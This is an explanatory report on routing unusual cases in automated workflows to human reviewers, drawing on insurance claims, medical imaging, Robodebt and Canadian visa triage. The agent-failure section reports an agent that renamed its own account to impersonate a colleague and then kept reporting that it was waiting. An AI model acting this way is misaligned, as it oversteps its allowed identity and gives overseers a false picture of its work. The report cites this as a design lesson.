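# Designing AI-assisted workflows for exceptions: routing unusual cases to people with the context they need

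## What an exception is and how work is divided between system and people

Many organisations let software settle routine cases, such as insurance claims, refund requests or purchase orders, and have people handle cases the software is not fit to settle alone. These cases are usually called exceptions. They may be unusual, uncertain, disputed or too consequential to leave to a machine. Exception routing is the set of rules and software that identifies exceptions and sends each one to a suitable person. A flag is the mark that sends a case to a person, the reviewer is the person who decides it, and the case file is the information sent with it.

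Two claims show how this works. Both arrive on the same morning at an invented claims office, which receives 10,000 claims a day.

In an ordinary claim, a storm has cut the power to a house for twenty hours and the owner wants 250 dollars for spoiled food. Software reads the form, matches the policy number against the insurer's records, confirms that the policy covers food spoilage, finds a storm in the weather data for that place and day, runs a fraud check, calculates the amount and pays it, all without anyone in the office opening the claim. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* (2025) describes a similar system in which seven AI agents (programs that each do one part of the job) take an Australian food-spoilage claim through the same checks in under five minutes. At Allianz, though, a person makes the payment decision.

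The unusual claim is for a similar sum. Firefighters shut off the street's power while they dealt with a fire next door, and the freezer held a child's medicine as well as food. The form is complete and the policy is valid, but the weather check finds no storm. If the software flags the claim, a reviewer can read the policy wording, ask for the pharmacy receipt and decide. If the software has only a rule that links spoilage to storms, it rejects the claim immediately. If the day happened to be windy, the weather check passes by coincidence and the software pays for the medicine as if it were groceries.

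### Four kinds of exception

In an early study of office computing, *Exceptions and Exception Handling in Computerized Information Processes*, Strong and Miller (1995) defined an exception as any case that a computer system cannot process correctly without manual intervention. They stressed that this includes customers' requests to depart from standard procedure and situations that nobody had in mind when they built the system, as well as errors. When designing a workflow, it helps to group exceptions by the reason a person has to step in, since each reason calls for a different way of finding the case.

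The simplest reason a case becomes an exception is that it breaks a rule or lacks data, as when a policy number matches no policy or an invoice has no date. A fixed check finds such cases without estimating probability, and often the remedy is just to fetch the missing item, which takes no judgment. But people can also leave data out deliberately. At the manufacturer that Strong and Miller studied, salespeople with revenue targets submitted "soft" orders, which lacked details of product options, to get a place in the production queue. The factory also had reasons to start on incomplete orders when it was short of work. Strong and Miller expected that a strict ban would only have led the salespeople to enter false details and correct them later.

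Sometimes the data are complete but the system can't interpret them with confidence. For example, a smudged figure on a vet's bill could be 180 or 780. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* (2026) describes a workflow for simple, high-volume claims in which software extracts the text from uploaded documents, AI models validate key fields and compare them with the policy data, and uncertain cases go to human experts.

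A case can also be unlike anything the system was built on, as the firefighters' claim is. These cases are harder to handle because the software may produce a confident answer to a question it was never designed for. A change in the business can also make ordinary cases unfamiliar to the system. Strong and Miller describe software that correctly assigned each ordered component to a factory when the company installed it. The company then opened some plants, merged others, and changed its rules for assigning work. The software kept using the old rules, so staff had to scan every line of every order for mistakes.

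Finally, the stakes may be too high for automation however confident the system is. Lemonade, an American insurer that settles many claims through a chatbot, says in its annual report for 2025 that the bot passes on claims that it is not authorised to settle or that raise concerns. In Australia, Allianz sends potential rejections to experienced claims handlers. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents on large language models, lists similar triggers for stopping an agent: sensitive data, an irreversible operation, or confidence below a set level. Better software should reduce the number of uncertain cases, but not the number of high-stakes ones, which the organisation's own policy determines.

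Any of these can become an unflagged exception, one the system doesn't recognise and settles as if it were ordinary, like the medicine paid for as groceries. The result may still be right by luck, but no reviewer sees the case at the time. Many exceptions can get through even heavy checking. The manufacturer Strong and Miller described handled about 100,000 orders a year and employed a hundred people to find and handle exceptions. About 8% of orders, or 8,000 a year, still left the process with an exception that neither software nor staff had caught. The factory found most of these, and customers found others when a product came late or did not work.

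The opposite mistake is to treat everything unusual as wrong. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that anyone who monitors an agent needs a signal that distinguishes a bad action from a merely unusual one. The firefighters' claim is honest, but a detector that measures only how unusual a claim is would put it in the same queue as a forged receipt.

### Coverage, threshold and calibration

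Coverage is the share of all cases that the system settles without a person, rightly or wrongly. Lemonade's coverage was about 55% at the end of 2025, based on its reported share of claims automated from start to finish. The same report says the bot takes the customer's first report without human help in 96% of claims, but that figure measures intake rather than decisions. Strong and Miller used "coverage" more strictly, for the share of cases that a system processes *correctly*, so comparing figures from different firms requires knowing which definition each uses.

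The threshold is the estimated chance of error above which the system flags a case. With a threshold of 5%, a claim with an estimated 3% chance of error goes straight to payment, and one with an estimated 8% goes to a reviewer. A lower threshold sends more claims to people and reduces coverage.

All of this depends on the system's confidence estimates, which can be trusted only if they are well calibrated. In a well-calibrated system, stated confidence matches actual frequency, so 90% of the cases given 90% confidence turn out right. Suppose the office's software gives 97% confidence to a hundred claims, but only 85 of them are right. All hundred would pass under a 5% error threshold even though 15% of them are wrong, so the office would be applying a much looser policy than the one it wrote down.

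Any check, whether by software or a reviewer, can miss a wrong decision or raise a false alarm about a right one. Approving the grocery price for the medicine is a miss, and blocking the correct payment to the storm household is a false alarm. An office can usually reduce misses by flagging more cases, but this causes more false alarms and takes more of reviewers' time.

### Who sees what, and at what cost

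An organisation can have people review every case before it is decided, handle only the exceptions, or check a sample of the decisions the system has already made.

Having a person approve every case looks like the safest of these arrangements. In its 2025 account of the Australian system, Allianz states as a principle that payout decisions are never automated and that a claims professional confirms each one. The company's 2026 account mentions escalation only for potential rejections, so it is unclear whether a person still confirms every payment. In the invented office, approval at even one minute per claim would take about 167 hours a day, a full working day for some 21 people, and nearly all of that time would go on decisions that needed no correction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* rates this arrangement as the strongest and the slowest, and warns that it degrades into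 rubber-stamping under heavy volume.

Software agents that work through long tasks add to the strain, because one task can contain hundreds of actions. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that an operator who sees every action may miss the one that matters, while a user who approves only the overall plan cannot catch a mistake in its details. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that action-by-action approval is already showing strain, and cites Microsoft's argument that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. It also cites measurements by the AI company Anthropic, in which experienced users let agents proceed without approval more often but also interrupted them more often. Left to themselves, people seem to move from approving everything towards stepping in when something looks wrong.

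If people see only exceptions, reviewers spend their time where the system expects trouble. Lemonade's bot assigns each claim it cannot settle to a particular expert, based on specialty, qualifications, workload and schedule. Allianz reports that it processed 49.7% of its German pet claims fully automatically in 2025. At both companies, about half of the claims in question still reached a person, so exceptions were much more common than the word suggests. These are the companies' own figures, and a high rate of automation does not show how many of the automated decisions were correct. The arrangement's weakness is that it relies on the system to flag exceptions. If the system settles the firefighters' claim as an ordinary one, no reviewer will see it.

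*Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents, in which an action can reach a reviewer in three ways: the designers set a checkpoint in advance, the agent asks for review when it is uncertain, or the coordinating software starts a review when it detects unusual behaviour or mounting cost. In each case the action pauses until the reviewer decides. The pause is essential because, as *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* observes, a person who is asked only after an agent has done something irreversible is being notified and has no control.

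Checking a sample takes the least staff time of the three. The system settles every case, and a person later checks whether some of those decisions were right. A hundred claims a day would be 1% of the invented office's volume. Because the sample includes cases that nobody flagged, it can turn up exceptions that exception routing misses, since routing sends people only flagged cases. But by the time the checker reaches a wrongly rejected claim, the customer may have given up, and nobody looks at the other 99% of claims. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the same drawback in a related method, the review of aggregate performance, which scales well but reveals harm to individuals late.

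Few offices need to choose just one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering them by stakes, with individual approval for cases that exceed a certain value or involve vulnerable people, and lighter monitoring for the rest. This seems right, though the hard part is then deciding which cases belong in which layer.

### From Taylor's manager to Bainbridge's operator

The idea of showing people only the exceptions is older than computers. *Shop Management* (Taylor, 1911; first published in 1903) describes the manager of a large business "fairly swamped at his desk" by letters and reports, each of which he thinks he should initial or stamp. Under Taylor's "exception principle", the manager should receive only condensed, comparative reports, in which an assistant has already marked every departure from past averages or standards, both the especially good and the especially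 bad. This would free the manager, Taylor wrote, to consider broader policy and the character of the important men under him.

An automated version of this scheme can easily lose two of its features. Taylor's exceptions included unexpected successes, whereas most flagging systems detect only problems. He also relied on a person who knew the business to read all the summaries and pick out the exceptions.

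Strong and Miller found that by the 1990s many managers wanted to eliminate exceptions. They accepted that aim where outdated software or bad data caused the exception, but thought it worked badly where the cause was a real conflict of goals. At the manufacturer they studied, the official policy was to treat orders first come, first served, but order staff worked from an unwritten list of important customers. Building the official rule into the software made requests for priority harder to handle but did not stop them. For cases like these, Strong and Miller wanted people's work and the software to be designed together.

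Their best example was a program that worked out how to assemble the components of an order. It handled 98% of orders correctly, and for the other 2% it showed technicians why it could not finish and let them complete the job by hand. Company policy required at least 95% coverage before a system went live, but one system for large, complex products went live at 80%, which displeased management. Strong and Miller thought the developers and order staff had made a sensible trade-off, since the remaining 20% were rare and complicated orders that would have been costly to program. The evidence comes from one company and a few expert informants, so the percentages should not be applied to other offices, but the reasoning about cost probably can be.

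They also worried that staff now handled the most complex cases without the chance to gain experience on simpler ones. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already made a general version of this argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft, where an operator watches automatic controls and takes over when something goes wrong. She argued that designers regard the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet leave him whatever they could not work out how to automate. The result may be an arbitrary collection of tasks with little support.

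The operator is then badly placed to do those tasks. Manual skill deteriorates when people do not use it. People can readily recall how a process behaves only if they use that knowledge often, and they develop it only through practice with feedback. A person who has been in control also knows the current state of the plant, which someone called in at the moment of failure has to work out from scratch. And a takeover usually means that something is already wrong, so an operator whose skills have declined needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, where people rarely need to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

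This argument comes from process control and is not based on measurements of skill loss in offices. Friedrichsen, in *AI and the ironies of automation*, applies it to office work done by AI agents. He concedes that a plant operator may have seconds to act while an office worker usually has longer, but he doubts that this protects reviewers much, since companies that buy agents for speed also expect people to check the output quickly. His example is an agent's plan that runs to a hundred lines or more, sounds confident throughout and is nearly always sound, but occasionally contains a serious mistake deep in the text. Claims reviewers would face a version of the same problem. If the software has settled every storm claim for five years, a newly hired reviewer may have to handle the firefighters' claim without ever having decided an ordinary one.

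## Why errors and losses gather in unusual cases

Software tends to make more mistakes on unusual cases than on ordinary ones, and those mistakes often cost more. In the invented claims office, these two effects together mean that unusual claims account for nearly all the losses. Its software gets 200 of its 10,000 daily claims wrong, an average accuracy of 98%. Suppose that 9,000 of the claims are typical and 1,000 are unusual, and that a mistake costs $200 on a typical claim and $2,000 on an unusual one.

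| Invented office, one day | Typical claims | Unusual claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 45 | 155 | 200 |
| Error rate | 0.5% | 15.5% | 2% |
| Loss per wrong decision | $200 | $2,000 | $1,595 on average |
| Total loss | $9,000 | $310,000 | $319,000 |
| Average loss per claim | $1 | $310 | about $32 |

The unusual tenth of the claims accounts for $310,000 of the $319,000, or 97%. Checking a typical claim can save the office a dollar on average, while checking an unusual one can save up to $310.

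An office might have only one of the two effects, a higher error rate or a higher cost per error. If every error cost $200, the unusual claims would still account for 77.5% of the loss, because the software gets them wrong much more often. If the error rate were 2% everywhere and only the cost differed, they would account for about 53%. A real office would have to measure both effects, and would first need a way to recognise unusual claims.

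### Few examples to learn from

Training adjusts a system to reduce its total error on past cases. A kind of claim that makes up one case in a thousand adds very little to that total, so the system can score well overall while learning almost nothing about it. The system also has fewer examples of rare cases to generalise from. If only five past claims involve firefighters cutting off the power, it has little basis for working out which details matter.

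*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that looks for hip fractures in X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital. The model found 98.1% of 643 fractures. A radiologist then labelled the fractures by location and appearance. The model found 91.1% of the cervical fractures (breaks across the neck of the thigh bone), which made up 13% of the total, and 90.0% of the subtle fractures, which made up 6%. These percentages imply that about seven of the roughly twelve fractures it missed were cervical.

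But rarity is only one cause of weak performance. The same researchers tested a model on limb X-rays, using a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only 11% of the abnormal images contained metal hardware, yet the model scored 0.98 on them, compared with 0.91 on all abnormal images, because hardware is easy to see. It did worst, at 0.76, on degenerative joint disease, which appeared in 43% of the abnormal images. The signs of that disease are subtle, and the labels marked only 60% of images with it as abnormal. An office's software could likewise handle a common, familiar type of claim badly, perhaps because staff recorded the outcomes wrongly for years.

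### Averages that hide weak groups

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues use the term "hidden stratification" for data with unrecognised subgroups that may affect a model's performance. An average score mostly reflects the largest groups, so a model can do badly on a small group without the average showing it.

Their clearest example is a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. It scored 0.87 overall on the same scale. A radiologist who reviewed its mistakes noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The model scored 0.94 on images with a drain and 0.77 on images without one. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the model could do fairly well by detecting signs of treatment. That is of little use to a hospital, which needs the software mainly for untreated patients.

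The researchers tried three ways of finding such groups, and each can miss some. Experts can label subgroups in advance, but only those they think of. An auditor can look for patterns in the mistakes, but may overlook a group that rarely appears. Software can cluster similar images and compare error rates between clusters. Clustering worked for the collapsed lungs, where drains appeared in 17% of the images in a high-error cluster and 84% of those in a low-error cluster. It did not separate the groups usefully on the limb X-rays.

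These results come from medical images and from image-recognition networks of the 2010s, so the percentages don't carry over to current claims software, but the problem persists. According to *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026), the standard medical practice is to break test results down by recorded attributes, which cannot reveal a weakness tied to an unrecorded property of the image. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) adds that failures often concentrate in technical, anatomical or demographic subgroups, and that developers may lack the information needed to define those subgroups. The invented office can likewise break its 98% down by region, policy type and amount claimed, but if no field on the form records who cut off the power, none of those breakdowns will isolate claims like the one involving the firefighters.

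### Rules and defaults built for the usual case

Hand-written rules can fail on unusual cases even when no machine learning is involved. Whoever wrote the rule linking spoiled food to storms probably didn't consider other causes. Because the rule works on nearly every claim, the office has little reason to review it.

Language-model agents are more flexible than fixed rules, but the software around them still contains defaults. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines public records of failed runs by teams of agents. One set contained 58 runs of Magentic-One, a system in which a coordinating agent directs others that browse the web, read files and write code. In 26 of these runs, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had produced. Someone who saw only the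 answer would not have known that anything unusual had happened.

Agents can also improvise badly when they can't complete a step in the expected way. In another record that Wang and colleagues describe, an agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for the location of some code. Instead of searching the staff directory, it changed the name on its own account to "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and waited. When the run ended 81 turns later, it was still reporting that it was waiting.

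Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed agent runs and found that in 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, no agent acted on it. The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because a language model did the annotation. The researchers looked only at failures and did not compare common tasks with rare ones, so their work doesn't establish whether agents fail more often on unusual work. It does suggest that an exception can go unflagged even when the information needed to flag it is already in the record.

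### When the unusual case also costs more

The evidence that unusual cases do more harm is weaker than the evidence that software gets more of them wrong. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues rely on what they call a "rough medical truism", that serious diseases are less common than mild ones. Their collapsed-lung example fits it, since an untreated collapse can kill while a treated one is usually benign. But in their joint-disease example, the model did worst on a group that was common and, in their view, seldom clinically important.

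Large insurance claims are plausibly more likely to be unusual, because a large loss is likely to involve more documents, parties and policy clauses, any of which can take a claim outside the usual pattern. But some small claims are unusual too, like the firefighters' claim, and some large ones are standard. The tenfold difference in the invented office is an assumption that a real office could test against its own corrected claims.

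### What an expert's time is worth

If losses gather in exceptions, it seems obvious that experts should spend their time there. Garicano (2000) makes this reasoning more exact with an economic model in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*. He shows that in organisations where it is costly to match a problem with a person who can solve it, it makes sense for production workers to learn the most common or easiest problems and pass the exceptional or harder ones to specialists.

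Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, start from a later version of this model and add AI. Each person has one unit of time and a level of knowledge, *z*, between 0 and 1. Each piece of work contains a problem whose difficulty also lies between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and nobody knows the difficulty in advance. A person solves the problem if her knowledge exceeds its difficulty, so *z* is also the share of problems she can solve alone. A solved problem yields one unit of output and an unsolved one yields nothing. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable "solver", and each request takes a fraction *h* of the solver's time whether or not the solver knows the answer. The number of workers, *n*, that one solver can support is therefore

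$$n = \frac{1}{h(1-z)}$$

Suppose, for example, that workers can solve 80% of problems, the solver can solve 95%, and each request for help takes a tenth of her time. One solver can then support 50 workers, who send her ten problems. Her help raises their output from 40 units to 47.5. She would produce only 0.95 units doing routine work herself, so she adds about eight times as much by working on the problems that others cannot solve.

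Ide and Talamàs then let firms turn computing power into AI agents, all with the same level of knowledge. They assume computing power is so abundant compared with people's time that people are the bottleneck. If the agents can work independently but know only about as much as the workers they replace, people move from routine work into problem solving. The most knowledgeable people gain, while the least knowledgeable lose because they compete with the agents and have to rely on less expert help. This case is probably the closest to a claims office that automates its ordinary claims.

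Better software lets an expert support more agents but leaves fewer problems that she can solve and they cannot. In the invented example, if AI agents replace the workers and can solve 90% of problems where the workers solved 80%, one expert can support 100 agents. She adds only 5 units of output, down from 7.5, though that is still far more than she would produce alone. Ide and Talamàs find that if the agents know as much as former solvers did, some of those solvers go back to routine work, while the least knowledgeable people take their hard problems to AI. AI that can only give advice helps the least knowledgeable people most, though total output is lower than with AI that can also work independently.

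Some evidence suggests that organisations do work this way. Ide and Talamàs quote Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924 that routine details never reached him and that he worked on exceptions. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg review the empirical research, which is still young, and say it has so far confirmed many of the approach's main implications.

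However, the model leaves out unflagged exceptions, the problem that matters most for exception routing. An example is when software pays the wrong amount without signaling any doubt. Workers in the model always know when they are stuck, and an unsolved problem causes no harm beyond the lost output. Every problem is also worth the same, so high-stakes cases get no extra weight. The argument for using experts on exceptions would be stronger if the model included those stakes, but weaker if it included unflagged exceptions, because experts can't help with cases that never reach them.

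The assumption about knowledge is also too simple for an office that uses AI. In the model, a solver can handle everything that a worker can, plus some harder problems. *The Turing Valley* (2024) drops this ranking and assumes that people and machines have different kinds of knowledge. Organisations can then gain by dividing problems between them, and by combining their knowledge to solve problems that neither could solve alone. The firefighters' claim fits this version better. It may be difficult for software, but a junior clerk who reads the customer's note would probably understand it at once. An exception that is difficult for the system therefore needn't go to the most senior person.

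### Robodebt and the error in routine processing

All of this assumes that the routine process is basically sound. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began with pilots in 2015, shows what can happen when it is not. The scheme automated the recovery of supposed overpayments of welfare benefits, though it did not use AI. Catherine Holmes, who led the public inquiry, set out its history in the *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023).

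Before Robodebt, the Department of Human Services already compared the income that people on benefits declared with the income their employers reported to the tax office. Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked the employer for payment details. Robodebt removed most of that work. The department planned to process 866,857 discrepancies from three past financial years, and the expected savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

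Under the new system, the department asked the recipient to explain the discrepancy online. If the recipient did not respond, did not explain it or agreed with the employer's figure, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer gave, often the whole financial year. When the fortnightly average was higher than the recipient could earn without losing benefit, the system treated the difference as an overpayment and raised a debt.

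A hypothetical recipient earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and receives benefits for the other half. While on benefits, she truthfully reports no income. Her employer reports $26,000 for the year, which averages $1,000 over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have hidden $1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. If the department asks her to confirm the annual figure and she does, because it is correct, the system still raises a debt. The law based entitlement on what a person actually earned in each fortnight so that people would get help when they had little or no income.

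The 2015 pilots gave a clear warning, because only about 40% of the people the department contacted responded. The Royal Commission calculated from those results that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate because they relied on averaging. The department nevertheless began sending 20,000 notices a week in September 2016, as many as the files its staff had once reviewed in a year. By 27 January 2017 it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online system.

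The media reported many complaints that summer, including an account of a young man's suicide. A Centrelink worker said that staff were not allowed to check the automated results against evidence that the person or their employer had already provided. The department paused the online system in January 2017 to make improvements, but resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in April that it was lawful. Earlier legal advice had said the opposite, and officials had given the Ombudsman a false explanation of that advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading colleagues who were preparing the original proposal and the other by misleading the Ombudsman. It made no such finding against the other four people the Royal Commission had referred, and it referred nobody for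 prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

Individual appeals did not stop the scheme either. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal set aside debts because averaging alone could not prove what someone had earned. The department followed those decisions in the cases concerned but kept using averaging in the others. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General advised that averaged income could not establish a debt without further evidence, and that November the government stopped raising debts solely on that basis. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off $1.751 billion in debts.

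Robodebt departs from the usual pattern because its rule failed in common cases. Income averaging worked for people with steady earnings, who were rare among people on benefits, and failed for those whose income varied. Peter Whiteford, a professor who wrote a report for the Commission, explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging was especially unsuitable for students, since the academic year does not match the tax year. ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts* describes his analysis of government data, which showed that almost nobody with income had completely stable earnings. An office that treated irregular earners as exceptions would have had to flag nearly everyone with income.

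A much smaller mistake of this kind would also change the totals for the invented office. If the software underpaid each of the 9,000 typical claims by $35, customers would lose $315,000 a day, slightly more than the entire loss on unusual claims. The office might not notice if it checks only whether the software applied the rule correctly, because all 9,000 payments would count as right. The 97% figure is reliable only if the office has checked its typical decisions against something other than its own rules.

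Exception routing would not have fixed Robodebt if it had sent people only the cases that looked unusual, because the wrongly calculated debts looked like normal output. Sending more cases to reviewers would not have helped much if they had to apply the same averaging rule or could not consult older evidence. Routing every case without a confirmed fortnightly income to a person who could ask the employer for records would have prevented many of the false debts, but this would have been close to the old process at many times the volume, and the promised savings would have largely disappeared. When a faulty rule produces many similar exceptions, the office has to stop using the rule, because correcting the cases one by one leaves it in place for the next person.

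Comparing a sample of the debts with payslips would have exposed the flaw, but the pilots had already exposed it and managers went ahead anyway. The Royal Commission found that the managers measured success by the number of reviews completed and the money saved. Its recommendations include documenting the basis for the assumptions behind such schemes, making the rules and algorithms available to independent experts, and considering setting up a body with the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. These measures let people examine the rule itself, so they can find a fault even when no individual case looks strange.

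## Deciding which outcomes may be automated at all

The Robodebt software could raise a debt against someone without an officer opening the file. An organisation should decide whether software may make decisions like this before looking at confidence scores, because a score estimates how likely a decision is to be wrong, but not how much damage a wrong decision would do.

Suppose the invented claims office lets its software accuse 20 customers of fraud a day, each at 95% confidence. Even if the software is perfectly calibrated, about one of those customers will be innocent. The same error rate on $250 payments would cost the office at most $12.50 per claim on average, which may be less than the cost of having someone check. The office can use a formula to weigh costs like these and set the threshold, but it should do so only for outcomes it is willing to automate at all.

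### Rating each outcome

The office starts by listing everything the software could do to a claim, including steps that people don't usually think of as decisions. If the software pays for the child's medicine at grocery prices, it has refused part of the claim. It could also hold a payment during an investigation or close a claim because the customer did not reply.

The office then rates each outcome by how much harm it does if it is wrong, whether anyone can undo it, how easily the customer can appeal, and who bears the consequences of an error. The ratings for the four main outcomes might look like this.

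| Outcome (invented office) | Harm if wrong | Reversibility | Ease of appeal | Who bears the error | Who may decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay in full | Money lost, usually a small sum | Poor: recovery costs more than it brings in | Rarely needed | The insurer | Software, up to a set amount |
| Ask for documents | Delay and effort | Good, if the claim stays open | Easy: the customer replies or phones | The customer, mildly | Software |
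| Refuse | The customer goes without money owed | Partial: late payment does not undo hardship | Hard without a clear reason | The customer | A person |
| Accuse of fraud | Lost cover and reputation | Poor once others have heard | Very hard: the customer has to disprove a suspicion | The customer | A person, with evidence beyond the score |

Adding these ratings into a single score would hide the reasons behind them. A payment is hard to reverse, but the loss is small and falls on the organisation that chose the software and can cap the amount. A refusal looks easier to undo because the office can pay later, but a family that can't afford to replace the medicine needs the money now. Customers may also accept a wrong refusal because they don't know the policy wording, so a low number of appeals is poor evidence that refusals are right.

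Asking for documents is low-risk only if customers don't lose out by not replying, as people did under Robodebt. The office should therefore rate the risk of the request together with whatever follows it, and have a person decide whether to close a claim for lack of a reply.

Some outcomes are too broad for a single rating. Refusing a claim on a policy that ended three years ago takes much less judgment than refusing one because of what caused the loss, and customers may gain little from waiting for a person to confirm an expiry date. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM) from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), makes a related distinction. It treats software that turns down payment cards a business decided in advance not to accept as only applying a person's decision, but software that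 evaluates someone's history to judge whether they are a risk as making a decision itself.

The software can also flag a claim for suspected fraud without accusing anyone, as long as the flag only sends the case to an investigator. If the flag also freezes the customer's payments, the office has in effect automated a penalty.

Developers of AI agents use a similar method to decide which actions need approval. The Amazon Web Services guidance *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* suggests as a baseline that agents may read data freely, need one reviewer for low-risk changes, and need stricter approval for financial transactions, deletions and messages to outsiders. Taken literally, this would put every $250 payment in the strictest group, so a claims office would have to adjust the baseline for the size of the loss and who bears it.

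AWS's advice on enforcement applies better to the claims office. Fixed rules should set the approval level, because a language model that reads the same untrusted text as the agent could be manipulated into rating a request as low-risk. For the claims office, this means making the software technically unable to issue a refusal, which is safer than instructing it not to. AWS also recommends a safe default, typically blocking the action, when no reviewer responds in time. But blocking a payment can also harm the customer, who is left no better off than if the claim had been refused.

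### Letting software grant but not refuse

In one-sided automation, software may grant a request but only a person may refuse it. If the claims office works this way and the software pays claims in full, any mistake the software makes without a person involved is an overpayment, and the office bears the cost.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) takes a cautious approach to automating visitor visa decisions. *Using Machine Learning to Triage Canada’s Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (Nalbandian, 2021) reports that by 2020 the department was using analytics to sort some online applications from China and India. In January 2022, IRCC announced that it was extending the method to all visitor visa applications from outside Canada. It stated that only an officer can refuse an application, and that the system "never refuses or recommends refusing applications" (IRCC, 2022).

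The software first looks for routine applications. These include those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, according to IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022), a briefing for a parliamentary committee. The software approves the eligibility of routine applications, and an officer then checks admissibility, meaning whether something such as a criminal record bars the person from Canada, and makes the final decision. An officer also reviews eligibility if the software does not approve it, according to a 2023 government statement to Parliament recorded by openparliament.ca.

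For visitor visas, software completes only part of an approval. IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software gives some applicants final approval, the electronic travel authorisation and a temporary measure for Ukrainians. Both use only rules that officers developed, whereas the visitor visa system also uses advanced analytics.

Canada also rates such systems by their consequences. The federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making, as issued in 2019, set four impact levels, from brief and reversible effects to permanent ones, and required a person to make the final decision at the upper two. IRCC's *Q-1772* (2023) lists the visa system at level 2. Outside scrutiny of the system began before the directive was issued. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022) includes a peer review from 2018 and acknowledges that the review does not cover everything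 in the directive.

Software that never refuses anyone may still make refusal more likely. An officer who receives a file for full assessment can infer that the software did not classify it as routine, and may start out suspicious. That suspicion is partly justified. If 100 of 1,000 applications deserve refusal and the software correctly approves 600 of the others, officers assess the remaining 400, and the share that deserves refusal rises from 10% to 25%. But the higher share does not show which applicants deserve refusal. Someone who has never visited Canada may miss automatic approval only because no earlier visit is on record, and could then face a more sceptical officer than a returning visitor with the same finances.

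Rules about who may refuse an application can't establish whether officers read these files differently, but a department could test this by mixing some applications that the software would have approved into the officers' ordinary queue, unmarked. If officers refused many of them, either the software would be approving too freely or the officers would have become too suspicious, and a second look at those files could show which. Mixing the files would also make it harder for officers to infer that the software had declined to approve an application just because it reached them.

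A workflow can also effectively automate rejections while people review acceptances. The ICO describes a hiring manager who considers a successful candidate's score, profile and responses but rejects another candidate with a click because of a low automated score. The rejected candidate gets less attention despite having more to lose from a mistake.

### What the law requires

As of December 2026, several laws limit which decisions an organisation may leave to software, and they differ in what counts as real human review.

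Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as a loss of income or a denial of insurance. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the EU's Court of Justice treats the article as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if nobody invokes it. An organisation may still automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must then let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result.

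The court's leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that supplies credit scores to banks. The question was whether SCHUFA makes a decision when it calculates a score, or only the bank does. The German court that referred the case found that a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the score counted as a decision because of this factual finding.

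If the claims office buys fraud scores and its staff refuse nearly everyone above a certain score, the score may also count as the decision, even though a person issues each refusal. Frequent agreement doesn't prove this, since a careful reviewer would also often agree with an accurate score. National Law Review's *Automated Decision-Making* advises businesses to check that the reviewer has enough information and authority to depart from the recommendation, and warns that routine approval is unlikely to be enough.

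In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million under the GDPR. According to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026), Uber's software had deactivated drivers' accounts for suspected fraud or low ratings, with no person involved in the decision, and the company had not adequately told drivers that the process was automated. Some deactivations were temporary, but drivers could not earn through the app while they lasted, which is a good reason to include temporary holds in the list of outcomes. Uber says it ended these practices by 2022 and now provides human review (Nairametrics, *Uber hit with $966 million fine over automated driver suspensions*, 2026). It has appealed the fine (Rijo, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*, 2026).

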